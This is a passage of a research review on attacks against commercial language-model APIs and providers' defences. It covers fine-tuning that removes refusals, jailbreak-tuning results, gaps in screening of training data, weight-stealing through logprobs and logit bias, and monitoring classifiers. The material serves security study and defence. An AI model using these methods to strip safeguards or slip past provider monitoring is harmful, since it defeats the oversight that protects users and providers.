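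Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. A model may forget its safety training when the new examples contain no refusals to reinforce it. Being helpful also conflicts to some extent with being harmless, so thousands of examples in which the model always does as asked may lead it to put helpfulness first. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further.

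*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a much larger effect on GPT-4. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets raised the model's average harmfulness score on AdvBench from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. In Qi and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's score only from 1.29 to 2.47. The two studies used different requests, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks.

Fine-tuning on harmless text may weaken safeguards less in newer models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on such text as a comparison for their attacks, and saw only a limited rise in harmfulness at every learning rate they tried. The text consisted of book passages, though, and a customer's data might look more like the Alpaca dataset.

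An honest customer may weaken a model's safeguards without noticing. A company might fine-tune a model to tutor high-school students, check that it explains algebra well, and never find out that it has also become more likely to explain how to write malware.

### Training a model to fall for a jailbreak

By 2025 most providers screened fine-tuning data, and Murphy and colleagues found that the attacks of 2023 no longer worked. Their own attack adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples, so the model learns to be unusually susceptible to that prompt. They then include the same prompt in their harmful requests.

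The study covered GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon's cloud service lets customers fine-tune. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three training passes. Murphy and colleagues scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with a judge that rates each reply from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible). Refusals and vague answers both score 0.

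The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on all the models in the main comparison. Plain harmful examples scored about 0.35 on GPT-4o, and adding only a style instruction to them doubled the score to at least 0.7.

GPT-4 shows how refusals and scores moved together. In this test, Murphy and colleagues deliberately used too few harmful examples to do much damage on their own:

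| What they added to the harmful examples | Requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| A jailbreak prompt | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| A neutral instruction about tone | 39.2% | 0.46 |

The neutral instruction worked better here than the jailbreak, although it has nothing to do with safety and wouldn't work on a model that hadn't been through the training. Murphy and colleagues can't explain why such additions matter so much.

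Fine-tuning also beat ordinary jailbreak prompts. Several strong prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Murphy and colleagues tried each prompt only once per request, though some of these methods rely on many attempts, so the comparison somewhat overstates fine-tuning's advantage.

Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse while bypassing its safeguards. To see whether fine-tuning did the same, the researchers gave four OpenAI models 570 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after any kind of fine-tuning, while the other three scored about as well as before. The researchers didn't test the Google and Anthropic models this way. Neither MMLU nor StrongREJECT measures how dangerous a model's help is. MMLU contains no harmful tasks, and StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is without checking whether it's correct.

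A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours. For GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's latest fine-tunable model, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of human work. Murphy and colleagues warn that newer models seem easier to attack in several cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, was much more susceptible than 1.5 Flash.

### Where a provider can catch a bad fine-tuning job

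A provider can inspect the data before training, the model after training, and the model's replies once a customer starts using it. It can also change the training itself. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists these as the main defences in current use.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two checks on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Microsoft runs automated tests on the new model using simulated conversations. If too many of the replies are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model.

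OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories, including illegal advice, threats and instructions for self-harm, and each category has its own pass mark. A model that misses any of these marks stays blocked.

Screening of fine-tuning data has improved a lot since 2023. When Qi and colleagues uploaded their 100 harmful examples, OpenAI's checks flagged none of them. General-purpose moderation tools caught 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4 caught all 100 when the researchers gave it the usage policy and asked it to judge the examples. Two months later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* found that OpenAI's filter correctly blocked harmful datasets for GPT-4. But in 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that Google's Vertex AI did not screen fine-tuning jobs, although OpenAI and Amazon did.

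Even good screening for harmful training data can miss examples that remove safeguards without containing anything toxic. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, which trained the model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%, and the GPT-4 judge did not flag them.

A test after training avoids this problem because it measures the model's behaviour, but the pass mark is hard to set. After one pass of training on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to nearly a third of harmful requests, so a strict test would fail some honest customers. OpenAI tells customers which categories their model failed and suggests adding training examples to fix them. Honest customers need that information, but it also gives attackers some feedback on their last attempt.

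The provider can also mix its own safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, 250 safety examples cut it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding more made little difference. Both fine-tuned models remained much less safe than the original, and the experiment didn't measure how the extra examples affected performance on the customer's own task.

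Later studies, among them Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, report defeating such checks cheaply.

### Does every tunable model come with an "evil twin"?

Murphy and colleagues argue that a company that releases a fine-tunable model, whether closed or open, also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable version that will help with any malicious purpose.

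The claim fits their results on refusal training. But a customer who fine-tunes a closed model never receives the twin, which stays on the provider's servers along with any filters the provider runs on prompts and replies. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not those filters. The provider can also delete the model or close the account, whereas the developer of an open model can't delete copies on other people's computers. Stanford HAI, a university institute that summarised Qi and colleagues' work for policymakers, wrote that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models "closer to" those of open ones, which seems more accurate.

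Murphy and colleagues got their harmful replies through the providers' own services, so whatever filters the providers were running in 2025 let most of these replies through. Attackers can also target the filters, as Hayase and colleagues did with OpenAI's moderation service.

OpenAI now describes stricter monitoring in *Safety checks*, a guide for developers. The company may hold back a suspicious reply while it runs further checks, and stop the request if the reply fails them. It may also block the individual user, and a developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. The checks cover all fine-tuned models, but OpenAI says it currently blocks individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which leaves out most of the requests in StrongREJECT. On Azure, Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters that check both prompts and replies.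 Customers can configure these filters, so the protection against a malicious customer depends on how far Microsoft lets that customer weaken them.

Murphy and colleagues didn't compare results with the filters on and off, so it's unclear how much these filters would reduce a jailbreak-tuned model's score. A filter probably works best on replies that are recognisably dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for a weapon. It will struggle to catch a fraudulent email that reads like any other email from a bank, so for that sort of misuse an attacker comes close to having a twin of the model without safeguards.

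The twin is also only as capable as the model the company lets people tune. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from early 2024, far behind Anthropic's best by the time of the study. Google, however, had let customers fine-tune a stronger model than any the study tested. In June 2025, *How to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 using videos via Vertex AI* (Nawhal and Hu, 2025) announced that customers could train Gemini 2.5 on images, audio and video as well as text.

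### What providers let customers train on

OpenAI introduced vision fine-tuning for GPT-4o on 1 October 2024. It said that 100 images could be enough to improve results, and charged $25 per million training tokens after a free trial month. Besides Grab's work on road signs, OpenAI's examples included Automat, a company whose bots operate other programs by clicking on what appears on the screen. Training on screenshots raised the bots' success rate from 16.6% to 61.7%.

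Before training, OpenAI scans the pictures and leaves out any that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Fine-tuning can still go ahead on the rest of the dataset. Microsoft also excludes people, faces and CAPTCHAs on Azure. The scanning may be overcautious. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer complained that the service had skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, though nearly all the pictures were of plants. Nobody has verified the complaint, and some of the skipped files had faulty links or formats.

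These rules seem to be about privacy, face recognition and getting past CAPTCHAs. They do little to keep the model refusing harmful requests, which depends on the answers it learns to give. Those answers are always text, because OpenAI doesn't accept images as outputs in the training data. So OpenAI still has to rely on the text screening and the test after training to stop an attacker.

Google Cloud's *Image tuning*, by contrast, lists no forbidden subjects, though it limits each example to 30 images of up to 20 megabytes. Its sample training example describes a man in a denim jacket standing on a road. The suggested uses include training a model to flag harmful pictures, and a customer doing that has a good reason to upload material that a strict scanner would reject.

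Amazon lets customers fine-tune some of its closed Nova models on images. *Fine-Tuning and Deploying Amazon Nova Models*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of sorting scanned documents by type. Customers can also fine-tune vision versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, according to AWS's *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models*. The Llama option adds little for an attacker, since anyone can download those weights and train them on their own hardware with no checks.

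### What training on images does to refusal

The most direct evidence that image training can weaken refusal comes from a 2023 experiment. Qi and colleagues connected Llama-2-7B-Chat to the vision model CLIP and trained the combined model on LLaVA-Instruct, a standard set of harmless questions and answers about pictures. The combined model's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 18.8%, more than with the text datasets Alpaca (16.1%) or Dolly (12.1%).

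That slight difference doesn't show that pictures are worse than text, since the three datasets also differ in their wording and the experiment had no version of LLaVA-Instruct with the pictures removed. The experiment also turned a text model into a vision model, whereas a customer who tunes GPT-4o or Gemini starts with a model that already handles images, and the developer may already have trained it to refuse requests about them.

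Training on images can also make a model safer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on examples of refusing harmful requests about pictures. They tested both questions about a picture and instructions to locate something in it, a task known as grounding.

| Test | Kind of request | Refused before | Refused after |
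|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (VLSU) | Question | 78.0% | 92.9% |
| Harmful requests (VLSU) | Locate | 9.7% | 96.5% |
| Biased requests (BBQ-V) | Question | 88.8% | 93.0% |
| Biased requests (BBQ-V) | Locate | 15.0% | 92.8% |

The training data covered the same two areas as these tests, which makes high scores more likely. Safety training on images can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. The same paper cites work by Rong and colleagues in which one safety dataset raised a related Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

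The first column of results, from before any extra training, matters more for vision fine-tuning. The model refused most harmful questions about pictures but followed about nine in ten harmful instructions to locate something. Refusal learned for one task had barely carried over to another task with the same kind of input. Grab and Automat trained GPT-4o for this second kind of task, locating things. If closed models have similar gaps, a safety test that uses only written questions would miss them. OpenAI doesn't say whether its 13-category test includes any pictures.

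The findings above do not demonstrate an attack on a closed model. In experiments, Qi, Zhan, Murphy and their colleagues removed refusal from closed models by training them on text alone. It is a fairly safe inference that an attacker could do the same with images, because the examples in a vision fine-tuning job also train the model to produce chosen text.

An attacker would have little need for images, because OpenAI's vision fine-tuning service also accepts text-only examples in the same file, and Murphy and colleagues had already used text to remove refusals from GPT-4o, the model the service trains. Images would help an attacker more than text only if they passed the provider's screening more easily or weakened refusal more than the same number of written examples. The first is plausible, since the screener has to judge what an image and an answer mean together. For the second, the best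 available comparison is the gap between 18.8% and 16.1% on a model from 2023.

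## What have providers restricted, and what do their APIs expose now?

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in early 2024, after Carlini and colleagues told them that an attacker could recover part of a model's weights by combining logprobs and logit bias. OpenAI has since restricted access further. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, and the company is closing its fine-tuning service, though it hasn't linked either decision to attacks. Image upload remains widely available.

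### A first restriction in 2023

OpenAI's API once let customers combine logprobs with a setting called echo, which repeated the prompt at the start of the reply. The API would return a logprob for every token of the prompt. A customer could send a question followed by the answer they wanted as the prompt, and see how likely the model was to give that answer. With the toy vocabulary, adding C to the end of the prompt would have returned a logprob of −2.408 for C, even though the model would have generated A.

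With echo, an attacker could score a target sentence in one query. PAL, which came after the restriction, needed about 36 queries for an average target sentence. Attackers on Gemini later had to extract this kind of score from a training loss. Echo was also useful for stealing weights, because a single long prompt returned a new set of top logprobs after every token.

In 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining echo with logprobs, but still allowed each on its own. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a precedent for one of the defences they propose, but they don't give OpenAI's reason. The API continued to report logprobs for tokens the model generated, which is why the researchers' trick of making the model repeat a token worked.

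### From the disclosure to March 2024

Carlini and colleagues thought of their attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products like ChatGPT. They built a test version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there.

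At about the same time, OpenAI was making logprobs easier to get. It added them to Chat Completions, the API for its chat models, on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog*. It isn't clear whether the researchers' warning came before or after that.

Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to use logprobs and logit bias together. Carlini and colleagues don't describe Google's change in detail. On OpenAI's forum, a developer reported in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned logprobs. A commenter in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, found the same on 4 March and added that the API could now list 20 logprobs instead of five. OpenAI's changelog has no entry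 for either change.

In the toy model, a bias of +3 on C used to produce a logprob of −0.408 for C, from which a customer could calculate C's original probability. After the change, the model still outputs C, but the API reports the logprobs as if there were no bias. The customer can still see the logprobs of all three tokens in the toy model, but with a real vocabulary of 100,000, they see only the 20 most likely tokens and can't use a bias to bring others onto the list.

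A customer can still force the model to pick any token by giving it a bias of 100. If the API then reported that token's true logprob, an attacker could collect the logprobs for the whole vocabulary one token at a time. OpenAI returns −9999 for tokens outside the top 20, which prevents this, whatever the company's reason.

OpenAI's changes made it harder to steal weights but did less to stop people searching for jailbreak prompts. They made one kind of prompt search simpler, because a list of 20 logprobs often included "Sure" without any logit bias.

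### The defences that the researchers proposed

The simplest defence in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" is to remove logit bias. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it has legitimate uses, such as restricting a model's output or imitating the effect of fine-tuning. As a compromise, they suggest a block-list, which would let customers forbid certain tokens but not make a token slightly more or less likely.

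They write that a block-list would prevent their attack, but this depends on how the API handles logprobs. Suppose that it calculates them after removing the blocked tokens. Blocking C in the toy model raises A's logprob from −0.408 to −0.313, because A and B now share all the probability. The size of that rise reveals that C originally had a probability of about 0.09:

1 − e^(−0.408 + 0.313) ≈ 0.09

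Carlini and colleagues exploited the same leak with a bias of −1. A provider can close it by calculating logprobs before applying the block-list, as OpenAI now does with logit bias, or by not returning logprobs. If the API always picks the most likely token and returns only text, an attacker who repeatedly blocks the top token can learn the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their logits.

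A provider could also change the model instead of the API. The attack works because the hidden dimension is smaller than the vocabulary, so Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear step in between and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. That would require much more computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the second of the two layers alone would need more than 10 billion weights (100,000 × 100,000), while Finlayson and colleagues guessed that all of GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion for each token.

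An easier defense is to disguise the model's size. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer and feeds them random numbers, keeping their effect too weak to noticeably change the model's predictions. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, look as if it had 1,024. An attacker would get the size wrong, but the layer they recovered would still contain the real weights, mixed with the fake ones.

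Their other proposals make the attack harder without ruling it out:

- **Noise.** The provider adds random errors to the logits, which blurs the sharp drop that reveals the hidden dimension. Enough noise would stop the attack but could also make the model less useful. If the errors differ each time, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers to make the error ten times smaller.
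- **Rate limits.** An attacker who sees fewer than h logits for each prompt can't tell that the hidden dimension is h. In the toy model, someone who could measure only A and B would never discover that C depends on them. At five logits per query, a provider could hide any dimension above 4,096 by allowing about 819 biased queries per prompt. But the provider would have to keep track of every prompt, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Pooling all customers' queries to catch this would create a privacy risk.
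- **Detection.** The provider looks for suspicious patterns of queries. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often beaten earlier systems of this kind.
- **One or the other.** A request can use logit bias or logprobs, but not both.

Google and OpenAI chose versions of the last defense, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. This is because an attacker with logprobs learns four gaps between logits from each reply, while an attacker with only text needs several replies to learn each gap.

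A tenfold increase would raise the estimated cost of finding GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension from $800 to $8,000, and of recovering its last layer from $8,000 to $80,000. That would deter a curious student but probably not a well-funded competitor. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings could leak logits, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of token is.

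### What OpenAI's current models return

OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, as of 25 November 2026, tells developers to remove logprob settings unless they switch reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers can apparently still get logprobs from those three. The rule was the same in October, before OpenAI added Terra to the guide. OpenAI's API reference now uses a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its examples, but the November guide doesn't cover it.

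A model with reasoning switched off also gives an attacker the clearest signal, because no hidden reasoning affects the logprob of "Sure". An attacker could therefore optimise a prompt on GPT-6 Luna and then try it on GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues built with GPT-4's logprobs worked on some Claude models and failed on others, so it's hard to predict how well a prompt would transfer.

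Support for logit bias is less clear. OpenAI doesn't include it among the settings to remove for GPT-6. OpenAI still listed it in the API reference in May 2026 and updated a help article on how to use it in July. But OpenAI also warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter in the reference, so these documents don't establish whether GPT-6 Astra accepts a logit bias.

Even if it does, the text-only version of the stealing attack should be much harder on a model that reasons. The attacker needs many replies that start from the same internal vector. If the model writes a different chain of hidden reasoning each time, the vector changes and the attacker can't combine the measurements. Developers also have to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so they can't use it to make the model more consistent.

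### What other services offer

Microsoft is more explicit about the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. As of 30 May 2026, its reasoning models up to GPT-5.5 supported neither logprobs nor logit bias, though every GPT-5 model on its list accepted images. Microsoft had published the same list of unsupported settings in July 2025. That list makes no exception for requests with reasoning switched off, although GPT-5.1 on Azure runs that way by default. Microsoft still documented logprobs and logit bias for its other models in May 2026.

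Other companies have made different choices. Anthropic returned no logprobs in 2024 and offered no logit bias, so it had nothing to change when Carlini and colleagues published their attack. Google's 2025 tutorial shows developers how to get logprobs from Gemini. All three companies' models, along with xAI's Grok, accepted images in Zhao and colleagues' tests this year.

| Feature | Service and models | Availability | As of |
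|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 25 November 2026 |
| Logprobs | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | 25 November 2026 |
| Logprobs | Azure: OpenAI reasoning models up to GPT-5.5 | No | 30 May 2026 |
| Logprobs | Google: Gemini on Vertex AI | Yes | 2025 |
| Logprobs | Anthropic | No | 2024 |
| Logit bias | OpenAI | Yes, but not necessarily on every model | July 2026 |
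| Logit bias | Azure: OpenAI reasoning models up to GPT-5.5 | No | 30 May 2026 |
| Logit bias | Anthropic | No | 2024 |
| Image upload | OpenAI | Yes, on models that accept images | 4 October 2026 |
| Image upload | Azure: GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.5 | Yes | 30 May 2026 |
| Image upload | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Yes, in Zhao and colleagues' tests | 2026 |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI | Active existing customers only | 18 November 2026 |
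| Fine-tuning, including images | Google: Gemini 2.5 on Vertex AI | Yes | June 2025 |

The older entries may be out of date, especially those for Anthropic. A model's features can also depend on who sells it. Developers have been able to use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, since 1 June 2026. OpenAI notes that the features there vary by region.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

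On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, the service that lets developers start training jobs without going through its staff. According to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum, the email described this as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". Customers lose access in stages:

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
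| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had never used fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Access to fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | Access to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

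The October date comes from the schedule OpenAI published in the summer. OpenAI promises to keep fine-tuned models running until it retires the models they are based on, but many customers won't have long. According to OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements as of 18 November, the four models in the last row will shut down eight days after the final training jobs. Some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity.

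The closure removes the service that Qi, Zhan, Murphy and their colleagues used to strip refusals from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's notice covers only its own platform. Microsoft has offered fine-tuning, including with images, for OpenAI models on Azure. Google has done the same for Gemini on Vertex AI, and Amazon for some of its Nova models. Amazon also let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku with text, as Murphy and colleagues did.

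Moving to another service could make an attack easier. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that OpenAI and Amazon screened fine-tuning jobs but Google's Vertex AI didn't. Google may have added screening since. If it hasn't, OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning will push some attackers towards a service with weaker checks, whose Gemini models are newer than GPT-4.1.

### Which changes were responses to attacks?

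Carlini and colleagues say that Google and OpenAI changed how logprobs and logit bias work in response to their disclosure. Google's 2025 limits on learning rate and batch size also followed a report by Labunets and colleagues. There is no comparable evidence that a disclosed attack prompted OpenAI's fine-tuning closure or the loss of logprobs on reasoning models.

OpenAI gave no reason in its notice about fine-tuning. The developer who posted the email guessed that the company wanted to save money, but had no inside knowledge. The timing isn't clear evidence of a security motive either. Qi's and Zhan's teams published their attacks in 2023, and OpenAI then spent nearly two years expanding the service. It opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, added support for images that October, and added GPT-4.1 and a new method based on reinforcement learning in spring 2025.

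OpenAI also let active customers keep training models for eight months, which would be a slow response to an urgent threat. In June 2026 it announced the end of three other developer tools: reusable prompts, a service for testing models, and Agent Builder. OpenAI looks more like it is simplifying its products than responding to a threat.

Two details could support the opposite view. OpenAI closed access to new customers before existing ones, as it might if it were worried about attackers opening throwaway accounts, but companies often close products in that order. It also gave only three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. But OpenAI mentions no such concern here, and it gave about three months' notice for three text-to-speech models as well.

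The logprob rule for reasoning models is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI groups logprobs with temperature and top_p, another setting that controls randomness. Microsoft's longer list also includes max_tokens, an ordinary limit on reply length that developers replace with a differently named setting. These lists may therefore reflect how reasoning models work rather than a security decision. A logprob for the visible answer is also less useful to a developer when it depends on one hidden chain of reasoning that could have turned out differently.

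The motive could still be protective. Microsoft warns customers that trying to extract a model's raw reasoning may break its rules and get their access restricted or suspended. A company that wants to keep the reasoning secret would have good reason to withhold the logprobs of the reasoning tokens, but that doesn't explain withholding those of the visible answer. Neither company connects its logprob restrictions to keeping the reasoning secret.

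### Safeguards that don't depend on hiding features

A provider can leave a feature available and try to catch harm when it appears. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs classifiers that look for cyber and biology misuse while the model is writing its reply. The classifiers can block the reply partway through, or pause it for several seconds while they check the text so far. OpenAI accepts that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because defending a computer system can look much like attacking one.

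These classifiers check the model's output, however the attacker obtained it. If a prompt optimised with logprobs and one written by hand lead to the same instructions for a cyberattack, both outputs should face the same check. This makes classifiers useful against attack methods that nobody has thought of yet.

Classifiers for biology and cyber misuse are much less useful when the output looks harmless, as it often does with prompt injections and doctored pictures. A query for stealing weights can produce a single ordinary token, which contains nothing for such a classifier to detect. Limits on logprobs and logit bias therefore protect against weight stealing in a way these classifiers can't.

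OpenAI also tries to trace suspicious requests to individual users. A developer's product may serve thousands of people through one OpenAI account, so OpenAI asks the developer to attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each user without revealing who they are. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off everyone else. Since 23 June 2026, developers have had a dashboard that shows which identifiers had requests blocked.

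The system works best against someone who misuses another company's product. An attacker with their own API account chooses the identifiers and can invent a new one for every request, so OpenAI would have to act against the whole account. Most of the attacks described so far need direct API access, because ordinary chatbot users usually can't turn on logprobs or start a fine-tuning job.

OpenAI also restricts who can use its more specialised cybersecurity models. Its Daybreak programme has had two levels of access since August 2026. Approved defenders can use general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while those with a separate approval can use models like GPT-5.6 Cyber to test whether an attack works on systems they have permission to target.

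On 4 June 2026, OpenAI expanded what its API reveals by letting developers request moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply in the same response. Developers can use the scores to filter their own products, but attackers can use them to see how close a text comes to passing moderation. Hayase and colleagues used scores from an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation service to build a suffix that got nearly all their harmful strings past it. The new scores should be less useful against the cyber and biology classifiers, as long as OpenAI keeps those classifiers' own scores private.

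## What do the restrictions cost legitimate developers and researchers?

Developers can replace much of what logprobs and logit bias gave them, usually by paying for more calls or accepting less precise numbers. Fine-tuning looks harder to replace, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Outside researchers lose the cheapest way to check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it.

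### What a confidence score is worth

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested several ways for a developer to find the labels that a person should check. In one test, the open model Qwen3-32B labelled the sentiment of short texts and stated its confidence in each label. It used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the labels.

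With so few confidence values, a developer has few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the developer had to move to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% of labels.

Logprobs fill the gaps between those values. A model that writes "95" may have come close to writing "85" or "90", so the researchers averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0:

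10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 91

With scores like this, a developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. On 10,000 texts, a person would have 1,160 fewer to check than with the plain stated confidence. The difference is this large partly because the previous threshold of stated confidence just misses the 98% target. A developer who accepted 97.9% accuracy could have used that threshold and rejected only 23.6% of the labels.

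Across four datasets, the advantage of logprobs was small. The table shows accuracy averaged over all possible rejection rates and cost relative to asking only for a label.

| Source of the confidence score | Needs logprobs | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | No | 65.2% | 1.0× |
| Agreement among four replies | No | 68.3% | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence | No | 71.3% | 1.7× |
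| Logprob of the label | Yes | 72.3% | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence in the two best guesses | No | 73.1% or 73.4% (the paper gives both) | 2.3× |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four replies | No | 73.4% | 6.8× |
| Stated confidence, weighted by logprobs | Yes | 73.6% | 1.7× |

So a developer without logprobs could ask for two guesses, pay about a third more, and lose at most half a percentage point. But the two-guess scores also bunch around a few values, so thresholds are still missing.

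Logprobs aren't clearly better for calibration either. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, the label's logprob was less well calibrated than the stated confidence. Other studies disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers measure calibration.

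*Express Your Doubts* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that developers shouldn't read logprobs as a model's beliefs. A logprob measures how likely the model is to write an answer, which can differ from how sure it is that the answer is right. For example, a model that is 70% sure of an answer gets the most questions right by giving that answer every time, so its probability of generating it should be 100%.

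### Models that grade other models

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9 and compared the results with human preferences on 2,985 pairs of answers. Taking the most likely score for each answer gave 84.0% accuracy, while using logprobs to average all the possible scores gave 88.0%.

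The average is better mainly because it breaks ties. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the other a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The likeliest score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counted as half right, this accounts for nearly all of the improvement:

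0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 percentage points

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually beats taking a single score.

But a developer can do even better without logprobs by showing the judge both answers together and asking which it prefers. With this method, GPT-4o's text alone was right 89.7% of the time, and logprobs raised that only to 90.5%. The method takes two calls per pair, because the judge has to see the answers in both orders.

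Logprobs also helped less when GPT-4o explained its reasoning before giving a score. The explanation largely determined the score and made the alternatives less likely, so averaging added 2.3 points instead of 4.0. Models that always reason, such as GPT-6 Astra, may behave similarly. If so, developers lose less from not having logprobs for those models than they would have with GPT-4o.

### What it costs to sample instead

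Without logprobs, a developer can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. The number of calls depends on the true probability p and the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate:

calls = p × (1 − p) / (standard error)²

Without logprobs, a developer needs 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900 calls to estimate a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01, and 3,600 calls to reduce that error to 0.005. With logprobs, one call would be enough.

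An attacker can sample too, so withholding logprobs raises costs for both. It usually hurts the attacker more, because the attacker begins with a reply that the model is very unlikely to give. If the standard error has to be a tenth of the probability, the numbers are:

| Probability of the reply | Calls needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | About 1 million |

A developer sorting reviews mostly cares about likely labels and can often identify them from a few replies, but a safety researcher looking for rare, dangerous behaviour faces the same obstacles as the attacker.

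Sampling does have one advantage for reasoning models, because counting the answers across repeated samples takes in many chains of reasoning, while the logprob of a visible answer reflects only the chain that led to it.

### Can structured outputs replace logit bias?

Carlini and colleagues note that logit bias can be used to imitate fine-tuning, as in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They don't measure how much developers would lose without logit bias.

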